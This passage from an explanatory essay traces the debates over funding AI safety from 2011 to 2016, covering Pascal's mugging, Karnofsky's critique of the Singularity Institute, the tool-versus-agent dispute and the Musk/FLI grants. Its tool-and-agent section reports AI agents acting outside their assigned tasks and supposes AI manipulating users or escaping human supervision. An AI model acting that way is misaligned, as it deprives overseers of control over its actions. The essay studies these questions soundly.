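Hanson suggested a rule that defeats the mugger's argument. If a vast number of people exist, very few of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others. The chance that any particular person is in that position should therefore fall as the number of people at stake rises, so the two roughly cancel. The rule also counts against Bostrom's argument, since it would be a remarkable coincidence to live among the few billion people who decide whether 10¹⁶ others will exist. But somebody has to live early, and a person who followed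 Hanson's rule strictly would keep ignoring a danger to humanity's whole future even after seeing good evidence of it.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

In August 2011 Karnofsky published a more general reply on GiveWell's blog, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. He argued that people have a prior belief about a gift before they see any estimate of its effects, because they know roughly how much good other gifts have done. A rough estimate should change that belief only a little, and a careful one should change it more. People already reason this way when they trust one restaurant's good average from 200 diners over another's perfect score from two.

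If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the rule for combining them is:

adjusted value = (m/s² + e/t²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/t²)

Here m is the average value in the prior and s is its standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around the average. The new estimate is e, and t is the standard deviation of its error. The formula weights m and e in proportion to their precision.

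Suppose that a typical good charity does one unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of one. Someone then estimates that a new charity does 1,000 units per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1,000. The adjusted value is (1 + 0.001) ÷ (1 + 0.000001), or about 1.001, barely above the typical charity's one unit. If the estimate's standard deviation were only 10, the adjusted value would be (1 + 10) ÷ (1 + 0.01), or about 10.9.

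| Estimate | Standard deviation of its error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.001 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10.9 |

In the first three rows, the larger the claim, the less it helps the charity. This also answers the mugger, who can always name a bigger number but becomes less persuasive if the uncertainty about his claim grows with it.

The experience of ordinary charities supports the general advice. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Singer said that $200 could save a life, a figure many people repeated. Within a few years, the leading estimate for a top charity was eight times higher. In 2011 GiveWell found that a widely used estimate of the benefits of treating children for parasitic worms contained errors that had made the treatment look about 100 times cheaper than it was. Researchers had studied these programmes in the field for years. Multiplying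 four guesses about a technology that did not exist left much more room for error.

### Does the bell curve fit?

The formula depends heavily on the shape of the prior. Before looking at any charities, a donor whose prior is a bell curve with an average of one and a standard deviation of one sees practically no chance that any of them does 1,000 units of good. Even 11 units would be ten standard deviations above the average, which should happen less than once in 10²² cases.

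In the last row of the table, a careful measurement gives 1,000, plus or minus 10, but the formula gives 10.9. That result is far outside the measurement's range and nearly as surprising under the prior. Most people who got it would conclude that they had been wrong about how much charities can differ.

There is evidence that health programmes differ greatly in cost-effectiveness. Ord compared more than 100 of them in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013). The best did about 60 times as much good per dollar as the middle one, and about 15,000 times as much as the worst. Some of that gap must be error, since the worm treatment was near the top of the same estimates. But if the programmes followed a bell curve centred on the middle one, a true factor of 60 would be practically impossible.

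A more realistic prior measures differences between charities as multiples, so a charity ten times better than average is about as common as one ten times worse. The same formula then applies to the logarithms of the values. If charities typically differ by a factor of ten, an estimate of 1,000 is adjusted to about 32 if it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and to about 2 if it could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

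Salamon's figure was about 12,800 times GiveWell's figure for mosquito nets. With this prior centred on the nets and a typical error of a factor of 1,000, AI research is about 2.6 times as good as nets after adjustment. With a typical error of only a factor of ten, it is more than 100 times as good. I find the larger error easier to believe for this kind of calculation, though centring the prior on one of the best charities anyone had found is generous to a group with few results. Karnofsky warned in 2012 that people judging a new project tend to compare it with organisations they have heard of, most of which succeeded.

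His adjustment therefore gives a good reason to distrust the estimate of eight lives saved per dollar, but it can't show that AI research was worse value than bed nets. Whether it was depends on how widely charities differ in effectiveness and how unreliable the estimate was.

### Did the institute rely on a tiny chance?

Karnofsky reported that the institute's supporters often told him its goal was so important that it would be a good investment "even at a tiny probability of success", however weak its arguments or its staff. He considered this a form of Pascal's mugging, and thought that disagreement about such reasoning explained much of the difference between donors who followed GiveWell's recommendations and those who gave to the institute.

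The institute's leaders rejected the same argument. Michael Vassar, its president until early 2012, and Yudkowsky both said so in replies to Karnofsky's 2011 post, as Karnofsky acknowledged. In an interview with the mathematician John Baez that year, Yudkowsky put the chance that badly designed AI would wipe out humanity at more than 10%. He said that if someone could show it was below 1%, he would drop AI and work on other neglected dangers first.

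Yudkowsky's answer is about the size of the danger, but a donor also has to ask how likely a gift is to reduce it. By Salamon's figures, a dollar had only about a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, and a $1,000 gift about one in a million.

A tiny chance of making a difference doesn't always make a request for money a mugging. One vote is very unlikely to decide a national election, but millions of votes together do decide it, and voters can see how each one contributes. A donor of $1,000 would be in much the same position if $60 million of research really had a 7% chance of saving humanity. The mugger's victims, however, could all pay him and still have almost no chance of saving anyone. The useful test for the institute's donors was therefore whether the whole programme had a reasonable chance of working, and most of the numbers in Salamon's estimate were guesses about that.

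### Greaves, MacAskill and Thorstad

Philosophers have since debated these early calculations in academic work. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill of Oxford argued that the best options in today's most important decisions are those with the best effects on the far future. In one example, they supposed that $1 billion of well-chosen spending on AI safety would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. That is $1 million for each one-in-100-million reduction in that probability, the same price as in the table earlier in this section.

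They used three estimates of how many people the future might hold. The lowest, 10¹⁴, assumes ten billion people live in each century and humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. At that figure, a dollar saves one life. At 10¹⁸ it saves 10,000, and at their main estimate of 10²⁴ it saves ten billion. They took about $4,000 as the cost of saving a life through the best health charities, so at even the lowest figure, AI safety was thousands of times better value. The price was still a supposition, though more cautious than Salamon's.

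In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that writers have inflated the value of reducing existential risk. He began with Bostrom's hundred million lives, which are spread over a billion years, or ten million centuries. Preventing extinction in this century would save all of them only if humanity also survived the dangers of every later century.

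If the chance of extinction is r in every century, humanity will last 1/r centuries on average. Ord estimated in 2020 that the risk over the next century was one in six. If it stayed at that level, humanity could expect about six more centuries. With a billion people alive at a time, those centuries would contain about six billion lives instead of 10¹⁶. Bostrom's reduction in risk of one in 100 million would then save 60 lives instead of 100 million. If that reduction cost $1 million, each life saved would cost about $17,000.

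At Greaves and MacAskill's figure of ten billion people per century, the cost would be about $1,700, still below their figure for health charities. Thorstad's objection removes the enormous margin that had let advocates be careless about the cost, but it doesn't make AI safety a bad cause.

It also contradicts the usual idea that a greater danger makes a stronger case for reducing it. If the risk is high in every century, there is more risk to reduce now, but the future that could be saved is much shorter. For humanity to last a billion years on average, the risk has to fall to about one in ten million per century. Advocates who expect both great danger now and a vast future must therefore believe that the danger is unusually high now and will later fall almost to zero.

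Muehlhauser had given a reason to believe this in his reply to Karnofsky. He argued that preventing a disaster from engineered diseases or nanotechnology would protect humanity for only a few years or decades, until the next dangerous invention, while a Friendly AI could use its intelligence to prevent every other existential catastrophe and secure a good future for several billion years. If he was right, a Friendly AI would end the repeated dangers Thorstad described, and work on AI safety was worth far more than work on any other risk.

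The estimate becomes large again even if a donor sees only a 1% chance that a safe AI would protect humanity for a billion years. One per cent of 10¹⁶ lives is 10¹⁴, which brings the result back to one life per dollar at the assumed price. Even a one-in-a-million chance would add more expected lives than the six centuries do. But nobody knows how to tell a one-in-a-hundred chance of a billion safe years from a one-in-a-billion chance, so the calculation depends on the kind of guess that Pascal's mugger exploits.

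## Why did GiveWell decline to recommend the Singularity Institute in 2012?

GiveWell declined because Holden Karnofsky, who did most of its work on the question, thought the Singularity Institute was a weak organisation with a dangerous plan for making AI safe. He published his reasons in May 2012 as *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, which became LessWrong's most upvoted article to that point, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky took sole responsibility for the arguments because his colleagues agreed with the conclusion but had not studied every step.

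Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing. Other readers included Dario Amodei and Cari Tuna, who later became one of the field's largest funders.

### Two years of questions

Karnofsky first gave his opinion of the institute publicly in June 2010, on GiveWell's blog. He thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but he didn't consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors to do good. In the comments he objected that most of the arguments in appeals to reduce existential risk would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the project or its staff. He had more confidence in work with results that somebody could check fairly soon. A charity that hands out mosquito nets,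 for example, can check whether people sleep under them.

Karnofsky accepted much of the institute's case when he interviewed its staff in February 2011. He agreed that an unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that a Friendly one, if someone could build it first, would be astronomically beneficial. But he doubted that this team's work would help to build one. Because the staff weren't looking for new donors, he asked whether he should tell existing donors to "hold", meaning keep supporting the institute, or "sell".

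GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky wanted to see an achievement that many people had attempted and few had managed, such as a patent or a successful product. The institute's staff replied that they had often changed direction. They said the programming language Flare might have become impressive if Yudkowsky hadn't decided it was the wrong problem. They were also wary of selling AI products, because knowledge that helped people build AGI could also help someone build an unfriendly one. Both answers are reasonable, but they gave outsiders very little evidence for judging the institute.

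Some supporters later complained about whom Karnofsky had interviewed. Louie, who had posted the institute's appeal at the end of 2011, objected that Jasen Murray ran the visiting fellows programme and wouldn't have known what funding the institute needed. He compared interviewing Murray to asking a random boy scout about the finances of the Boy Scouts of America. Karnofsky answered that he had asked Michael Vassar, the president, whom to meet, and Vassar had sent him to Murray. He had also shown his notes to Murray, Vassar and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, and added their corrections.

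The complaint therefore doesn't show unfairness, though Louie may have been right that Murray was a poor source on the budget. In January 2012 Karnofsky wrote that the institute's representatives now implied they could use more money but hadn't shown any interest in explaining this to him. By then the institute's published strategic plan already listed uses for another $500,000 a year.

Karnofsky's phone call with Jaan Tallinn in May 2011 led to six weeks of emails in which they discussed an AGI that works like Google Maps, an idea that became central to the dispute with the institute. Tallinn thanked Karnofsky for raising a scenario he "hadn't even considered".

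### A proof that nobody could test

Karnofsky's first objection in 2012 was to the institute's goal. He imagined the institute building an AGI, writing a formal argument that the AGI's goals were Friendly, and switching it on after a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that this would lead to a disaster as bad as one caused by an unfriendly AI.

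He could see several places for a fatal mistake:

- The proof might contain an error.
- The proof might be valid, but for a mathematical definition of safety that fails to capture what the programmers meant.
- The definition might capture exactly what they meant, and what they meant might turn out to be terrible.
- The goals might be right while the AI's picture of the world was wrong, in a way that nobody noticed until it had already changed a great deal.

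For the first two, he quoted Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work on cryptography. Cryptographers have spent decades learning how to prove that a code is secure, but they still publish proofs that turn out to be wrong. They can at least replace a broken code, whereas by the institute's own account, people might not get a second attempt at a superhuman AI. Karnofsky's underlying belief was that complex plans usually fail when people can't test and correct them along the way.

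Yudkowsky replied in June that he had never expected a proof to guarantee safety, only to show that the AI's goals would survive its changes to itself. He thought disaster was certain without such a proof, but that the AI might work with one if the programmers had also chosen the right goals. He also asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that a hundred careful experts would miss something. He argued that there must be a limit to how complicated human wishes are, because the human brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions.

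That is true, but a finite list of traps can still be too long for a hundred people to complete. Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his 90% figure.

Muehlhauser's answer in July, in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, didn't depend on the exact number. He agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and added more ways it could fail, but he thought not trying was worse. If an AGI built without any safety theory had a 99% chance of killing everyone, and one built with the best available theory had a 91% chance, Karnofsky's estimate would be correct, but the theory would still save 560 million of the seven billion people then alive, on average.

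Muehlhauser was right that the first objection isn't enough to show that the research was worthless. If people are going to build an AGI anyway, a small improvement in the odds of a good outcome is worth a lot. But the objection is a very good reason not to switch on such a machine if there is a safer alternative, and Karnofsky thought there was one.

### Tools and agents

Google Maps considers many routes, gives each a score and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called software of this kind a "tool", and software that carries out its own choice an "agent". Both begin with the same calculation:

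| | Tool AI | Agent AI |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Calculate which action scores best, using existing data | Calculate which action scores best, using existing data |
| Second step | Report that action and its likely consequences | Carry out that action |

A tool might misunderstand a question and rank a bad answer first, but Karnofsky saw no reason for it to deceive anyone, because it isn't instructed to bring about anything in the world. A superhuman tool could still be extraordinarily useful. Researchers could even ask it how to build a safe agent, and its help might make all earlier work on Friendly AI obsolete.

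Karnofsky thought people should expect AGI to arrive as a tool, because nearly all existing software could run as one. IBM's Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could just as easily have displayed its best guesses with a score beside each. But the institute assumed in its arguments that AGI would be an agent. Omohundro's paper on AI drives, which supporters often recommended to Karnofsky, defined an AI as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world.

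Yudkowsky answered that a tool sounds simple only when it is described in English. Google Maps searches a map that people have already drawn. A general tool would have four jobs, any of which could go wrong: working out what its user wanted, predicting the effects of any possible action, searching through more plans than it could check, and explaining its choice.

In one of his examples, which came from a LessWrong reader, a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which ends the disease at no cost. Karnofsky could reply that his tool would score medical treatments, whereas this program scores the effect of its own words. But a tool that explains itself well needs some measure of a good explanation, and if that measure depends on how the user reacts, the same problem arises.

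People also could not always check a tool's advice. If it recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm this by reading the sequence. A doctor who uses the sequence on trust has let the program decide. Yudkowsky also pointed out that people took about 30 years to find a way to solve any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A tool that could beat humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, which is much harder to supervise than a search for a route.

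He concluded that a safe tool needed the same experts as a safe agent. He also defended the institute's silence on tool AI by pointing out that prominent thinkers such as Marvin Minsky, I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge had proposed many different answers to the dangers of AI without settling on this one. That defence is fair for the institute's early years but weaker for 2012, since Karnofsky had argued about tool AI at length with one of the institute's main donors a year earlier.

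Tallinn had raised a different problem in those emails, which was that a programmer could easily turn a tool into an agent by adding a loop that repeatedly asks the tool for the best action and carries it out. In his example, the loop asks which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere. He expected competition to push developers towards less human supervision, because an AI wastes time when it waits for a person. Muehlhauser similarly argued in 2012 that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world.

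Karnofsky agreed that adding the loop would probably be easy, but he didn't expect sensible people to do it. He told Tallinn that connecting a car to Google Maps was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He expected developers to connect an AI to the world only once they were very confident that it was safe. Anyone reckless enough to do it sooner would also be too reckless to slow down for a theory of Friendliness, so he thought the right defence was security against such people.

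Yudkowsky thought this was wrong about how ordinary software works. A car's stability control acts without waiting for the driver's approval, and trading programs buy shares within microseconds. Programs wait for human input when it is worth the delay, which it often isn't.

### What companies went on to build

At first, the new AI systems fitted Karnofsky's picture well. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, wrote an answer and left the user to decide what to do with it. It could discuss almost any subject, although nobody had given it a formula for the kind of world it should bring about.

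By 2025 companies had added the loop. OpenAI and Anthropic were selling coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, in which a program runs the commands that the AI model writes, returns the results to the model and repeats until the task is finished. This is essentially Tallinn's design with a more useful goal. Companies built it for roughly the reason Yudkowsky gave, since having a person approve every command slows the work down, and customers will pay for a finished job.

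Karnofsky was right that developers can separate an AI's calculations from its actions. The same model can advise one user and act for another, and many agents can ask for permission before they do anything important. But he was wrong about how long developers would wait before running powerful agents. In August 2026 METR reported that OpenAI's agents had acted outside the task they were given, so a leading company was running such agents before it could reliably keep them to their instructions. These developers employ safety researchers and would have good reason to use a safety theory that worked, so they aren't the reckless people he had in mind.

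He also expected tools to be easy to understand, because he thought people would write the part that makes predictions, probably by copying the human brain's method. In 2011 he supported this by noting that people had written the winning chess programs and that no machine had taught itself to play from the rules alone. DeepMind's AlphaZero did so in 2017. Language models also learn from data, and engineers can't read a model's reasons from its billions of learned numbers.

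Events have in one respect followed Karnofsky's advice more closely than the institute's plan. He suggested giving software more freedom step by step, after experiments had shown that each step worked. Companies have released many weaker agents, seen them fail and changed them, so nobody has yet had to rely entirely on an untested proof. It is still unclear whether this approach will work for machines far more capable than people, because the institute most feared mistakes that would leave nobody able to correct them.

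### How many things had to be true?

Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's scenario required many specific things to happen. It seemed to need a sudden jump from software that is good at single tasks to an AGI that is good at everything. He thought it more likely that specialised programs would first transform the world, including the study of AI. For example, a program that only did philosophy, but did it better than any human, could quickly reproduce and surpass all of the institute's work.

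Karnofsky also argued that making an AI Friendly might not be a separate problem from making it intelligent. Engineers judged the intelligence of Apple's assistant Siri by how much it helped people, so a version that kept misunderstanding its users would have counted as unintelligent. For such reasons, he thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

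A donor could combine this with Karnofsky's first estimate. If there was less than a 10% chance that Friendliness theory would matter, and less than a 10% chance that an AI built with it would turn out well, there was less than a 1% chance of both. A donor who counted all future lives might still think a chance that small was worth funding, though Karnofsky distrusted such reasoning as a form of Pascal's mugging.

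In his reply, Muehlhauser gave a version of the case with fewer assumptions:

1. Machines will eventually do most tasks, because people can copy and modify them so easily.
2. They won't necessarily do what people want.
3. Research can make it more likely that they will.
4. Some of that research should start now, since it may take a long time and companies have little reason to pay for it.

None of this requires an intelligence explosion, and Muehlhauser added that change could be sudden even without one. If computers were already plentiful when someone wrote the right software, the world could go from one AGI to ten billion as fast as computers could copy the software. He also said that a Friendly AI team would not commit to one theory, and that part of its job would be to judge which research was likely to remain useful.

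Tallinn had already argued that Karnofsky's own scenario assumed too much. Tool AI would make the institute's work worthless only if the first AGI was a tool, it had no harmful side effects, and nobody could use it to build a different kind of AGI. Tallinn thought the chance of all three was below 10% and probably below 1%. Karnofsky replied that any prediction can look unlikely if someone divides it into enough conditions. He was right, but his reply also weakens his own third objection.

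Muehlhauser's four steps are the better argument on whether AI deserved research. They help much less in deciding whether to fund the Singularity Institute, because they support funding any competent group that studies the long-term effects of AI, including Bostrom's at Oxford.

Karnofsky was less sceptical of the danger than his three objections might suggest. He had other doubts, such as whether a powerful AI would attack people at all. He pointed out that humans are far more intelligent than mosquitoes and would like to be rid of many of them, but haven't managed it. Humans might well prefer to make a deal with mosquitoes if they could. If doubts like these had been his only ones, he wrote, he would have found the institute's case strong.

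### The case against the organisation

GiveWell usually recommended charities that used methods with a record of success. Nobody had a record of making AGI safe, so Karnofsky had to judge the institute largely by its people. He liked their sincerity and their willingness to be unpopular, but he found little evidence that they were suited to the job.

Karnofsky thought that an organisation making such important claims should have attracted more impressive supporters. Thiel and Kurzweil were publicly associated with the institute, but he could find no public statement by either man endorsing its theory of Friendliness. From their talks at the Singularity Summit, he suspected that they disagreed with it. Thiel wanted faster innovation, while Kurzweil expected safety to come from openness and strong institutions. Muehlhauser accepted most of this criticism and said that, as far as he knew, the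 institute hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements.

The institute also published little for the size of its staff, who seemed to spend much of their time on blog posts, rationality training and Yudkowsky's popular books. Muehlhauser explained that this was deliberate, because the institute first had to build a movement that could supply the money and the exceptional mathematicians for a Friendly AI team. Ord's later work on timing supports that plan. But outsiders would have found it hard to tell whether the institute was preparing to do research or had drifted away from it.

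Karnofsky seems to have been most troubled that the institute's staff and supporters believed they were unusually rational but did little to test this belief. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and enjoyed them. But a person can write good essays about basketball without being able to play, and he wanted evidence such as a successful business, a major award or a clear invention. A group that is too sure of its own reasoning may blame disagreement on its critics' thinking and miss the chance to improve its arguments.

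The staff had mentioned one possible test in 2011, though it was still only an idea. Vassar wanted to assemble respected experts to make sense of confusing research on subjects such as nutrition. This would be useful in itself and might show that the institute could recognise good thinking.

Muehlhauser replied that rationality is a weak predictor of success, because success also depends on things like money, intelligence and hard work. If so, the lack of prizes and companies is weak evidence against the institute, but its supporters then needed other evidence that they reasoned better than everyone else. He conceded that the staff, himself included, had often overestimated their rationality.

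### The theft and the repairs

Karnofsky was also bothered by the 2009 theft of $118,803, about 22% of that year's $541,080 budget. He thought this showed a serious failure in hiring, financial controls or both, and he had seen no satisfactory public explanation from the institute.

Muehlhauser wrote that two former employees had taken the money, and that early in 2012 the institute had won court judgments requiring them to repay all of it. It had recovered several thousand dollars so far. It now had fewer bank accounts, and at least three staff members checked them regularly, as did a treasurer who was neither an employee nor a board member.

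In the discussion below his reply, someone from the institute said the board had expected donors to punish it for reporting the theft, but had done so anyway, partly because embezzlers often move through several charities before one prosecutes. The board deserves some credit for that, since a charity looks better if it hides a theft than if it admits it.

The same discussion exposed another weakness, the institute's lack of an outside audit. A reader said that a friend studying accounting would never give to a charity without one. The institute answered that it was hiring a bookkeeper to prepare its records for an audit, and that California didn't require audits for charities with donations below $2 million a year. Its strategic plan had promised audited accounts eleven months earlier.

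Muehlhauser was more critical of the institute's past than Karnofsky had been. The institute had recently acquired a donor database, a strategic plan, staff work logs and proper expense tracking. He said these all came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When someone on LessWrong claimed that the improvements would have been impossible without more money, he replied that many of them had cost little and that the real obstacle had been "a gap in general rationality". After he became director, he phoned the institute's advisers, and most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice before.

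Muehlhauser's admission is strong evidence that Karnofsky was right about the management. A new director has some reason to make his predecessors look bad, but Muehlhauser was also asking readers for donations, which gave him a reason not to admit past faults. The admission also suggests that the faults were fairly easy to fix.

When Karnofsky met the organisation's leaders again in October 2013, thirteen years after its founding, it was doing more of the research it had promised. Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that Muehlhauser and two colleagues were organising workshops, and that one researcher was extending a mathematical result from a workshop the previous November. Yudkowsky's next job was to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, since outside mathematicians would need such a list before they could help.

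### Why keep the money for later?

Karnofsky suggested that donors who cared about existential risk put their money into a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which they could recommend grants later. They could include "existential risk" in the fund's name to show publicly what the money was for. He rejected the argument that people should support the institute because nobody else was doing the work. If donors withheld their gifts, he argued, the institute would have a reason to improve, and a better organisation might appear.

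Still, the case for giving the institute some money seemed stronger to him than the case for giving it as much as it already had. He said that more impressive achievements or endorsements, among other things, could change his mind, and he promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies.

Muehlhauser objected that the charity running such a fund would not have to follow the donor's wishes, although it usually would. He also thought reforming the Singularity Institute was easier than starting again, because it already had donors, staff and experience in a very unusual kind of work. Some readers agreed, including one who gave $3,000 after reading his reply and another who gave $1,100.

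Karnofsky's advice to wait was sound for one donor with doubts. That donor would lose little by waiting a year or two, and the institute was changing quickly enough for the donor to learn something in that time. The advice would have been riskier if every donor had followed it, because the institute had spent slightly more than it took in during 2011. If most of its supporters had stopped giving, it might have had to dismiss the people carrying out the reforms.

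Karnofsky still called reducing global catastrophic risks a promising cause. GiveWell had recently started GiveWell Labs, which could consider any kind of charity, and he put these risks on its agenda. He had never argued that AGI was too remote to matter. When Tallinn told him in 2011 that AGI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades, Karnofsky answered that the estimate didn't sound unreasonable.

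## What persuaded larger funders between 2014 and 2016?

In 2012 Karnofsky advised donors to keep their money for later. In 2016 he made AI one of Open Philanthropy's top priorities, and by then Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had paid for the first large round of research grants. Both accepted an argument close to the one the Singularity Institute, a small charity in California, had made for a decade. But people at Oxford and Berkeley were now making it too, and they had dropped the parts that required donors to believe in Friendly AI.

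### Bostrom's advice to donors

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom developed his earlier argument that a superintelligent machine might arrive suddenly and have goals that conflict with human interests. Besides his old example of the paperclip factory, he imagined an AI whose only goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. To do this, it turns the solar system, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer, into a computer. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Open Philanthropy stressed that the AI in such stories pursues a flawed goal exactly as people gave it, rather than misunderstanding what they want.

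In his last chapter, Bostrom argued that the value of a discovery lies mostly in having it sooner, because someone else would usually have made it later. A mathematician who proves a theorem ten years early gives the world ten extra years to use it. Most theorems can wait, and a superintelligence could probably prove them quickly, so Bostrom wanted talented people to work on problems that need an answer before superintelligence arrives. He preferred problems whose solutions would help in many possible futures, and on which a little extra effort would make a real difference.

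He thought strategic analysis met these tests because a single overlooked consideration can show that a whole plan is heading in the wrong direction. He thought building capacity did too, meaning people and money that could be redirected to whatever turned out to matter. He particularly wanted an early network of donors who understood existential risk and could judge ways of reducing it, so that they could influence the field's culture before people with worse motives did.

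This request was easier to accept than the Singularity Institute's. A donor could doubt that anyone would ever prove an AI Friendly and still pay for analysis that might confirm the doubt. Funding it could also hardly fail, since almost any spending on people and discussion counts as building capacity. The request suited Bostrom, whose institute at Oxford had a budget of only about £700,000 in 2013. Ord's paper on timing, from the same year, supports the advice, but Ord also worked at that institute.

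### A century of reports

Eric Horvitz, who had convened the AAAI panel in 2008, and his wife, Mary Horvitz, endowed the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Stanford University announced in December 2014. A standing committee would commission a new report on AI and its effects every few years for a century. Horvitz included the possible loss of control over AI systems among its topics, along with privacy, law and jobs.

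An endowment avoids much of the problem of timing, because if the money lasts a hundred years, nobody has to guess whether AGI will come in 20 years or 80. But a study spread over a century can't do much in any one year. The Horvitzes' gift also didn't commit anyone to the institute's fears. In the first report, published in September 2016, the study's panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humanity.

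### The letter that almost anyone could sign

The Future of Life Institute was a new, volunteer-run organisation near Boston whose co-founders included Jaan Tallinn and whose president was Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, attended by AI researchers and people worried about existential risk. An open letter followed. According to the institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), its signatories, who included many leading AI researchers, argued that AI had become successful enough for researchers to study how to make it "robust and beneficial" as well as how to make it work. The letter contained no forecast of an intelligence explosion.

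The institute published a list of research priorities with the letter. It divided the work for computer scientists into four parts:

- **Verification:** proving that a system has the formal properties its designers wanted ("Did I build the system right?")
- **Validity:** making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements doesn't also do things nobody wanted ("Did I build the right system?")
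- **Security:** preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system
- **Control:** keeping meaningful human control over the system once it is running

Verification covers the kind of proof that MIRI wanted, while validity covers Karnofsky's 2012 objection that a proof might be correct for the wrong definition of safety. Both sides of that dispute could apply for the same money. Superintelligence was one of many topics, and lawyers could study who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, while economists could study jobs.

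Such a broad letter attracted famous signatories, but it is hard to tell what they believed from their signatures. Open Philanthropy admitted that it didn't know how many of them thought loss of control was a problem worth studying, and argued that either possibility strengthened the case for work on it. If they did think so, their opinion was a reason to take the danger more seriously. If they had signed without considering the question, the people best placed to examine it were failing to do so, which was also a reason to prepare.

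That reasoning looks rigged because both answers lead to more spending, and it is defensible only if the answers support different claims. A considered endorsement would be evidence of danger, while a careless signature would be evidence of neglect, and many neglected concerns turn out to be unfounded.

### Musk's $10 million

Musk attended the conference, and on 15 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute announced that he was giving it $10 million for research. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him explaining the gift by pointing to the letter: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Most of the money was for technical research, and the rest was for fields such as economics, law and ethics, according to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015), where Musk was an adviser.

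The institute offered $6 million of it in a first competition. Applicants sent short proposals by 1 March, expert reviewers chose who could submit full ones, and a panel made the final decisions in late June. Nearly 300 teams applied, asking for almost $100 million. The panel chose 37 projects, and the institute planned to give them about $7 million over three years, an average of roughly $190,000 each.

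Open Philanthropy gave the extra $1,186,000, about a sixth of the total. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that its staff read the first proposals and concluded that $6 million would leave several promising ones without funding. The institute also had to spend Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year. If the panel had spent $500,000 of the first year's money on one-year projects, it would have had $500,000 left over in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy's grant let the panel choose short projects without wasting Musk's money.

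The winners show how far the subject had spread. Three projects, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford, were on AI that learns people's preferences by watching them, much as Yudkowsky and colleagues had suggested in 2010. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University would work on AI that explains its decisions. Heather Roff received $136,000 to study human control of weapons, and Oxford and Cambridge shared $1.5 million for a research centre, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. MIRI also won a grant for Benja Fallenstein's work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values.

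The grants were the first open competition to offer mainstream academics money for research on managing AI. Tegmark made a broader claim, that "this is the first time there's been an investment in the other" side of AI, the wisdom to manage it (Carrier Management, 2015). That was unfair to the people who had supported the Singularity Institute for fifteen years.

GiveWell also described faults in the competition. The institute's summary of the reviewers' opinions had led Open Philanthropy to expect more very strong proposals than it found. Communications of the ACM reported that the institute planned to make most grants between $100,000 and $500,000, but the institute then told finalists that they had a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000. Some strong teams from leading universities withdrew. GiveWell thought this might partly explain why few of the winners worked on deep learning,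 which trains large networks of artificial neurons on data. This gap was unfortunate because deep learning later produced the most capable systems.

The funders and applicants also knew one another well. Luke Muehlhauser had left MIRI to become a GiveWell analyst, and his successor at MIRI, Nate Soares, shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts. GiveWell disclosed these ties, and a panel of experts made the awards, which reduced the risk of favouritism. But the panel included Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers. He had argued for 11 proposals in the first round, four of which eventually won grants, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). A panel also could not remove the risk that everyone involved had come to favour the same ideas.

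Two years after the competition, Open Philanthropy counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the 37 projects. About eight of the projects had missed the cutoff for funding until Open Philanthropy added money, so it paid roughly $150,000 for each. Six of those eight had gone fairly well. Across the whole programme, it thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow and nine others were promising. But it had become more worried that some academics would describe their existing research as safety work and carry on as before, a predictable risk when a funder asks for proposals that almost anyone can write.

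### OpenAI's different answer

In December 2015 Musk backed a very different plan when he, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others announced OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory that would build advanced AI itself. Its funders, who included Peter Thiel, committed $1 billion, although the founders expected to spend only a tiny part of it in the first few years.

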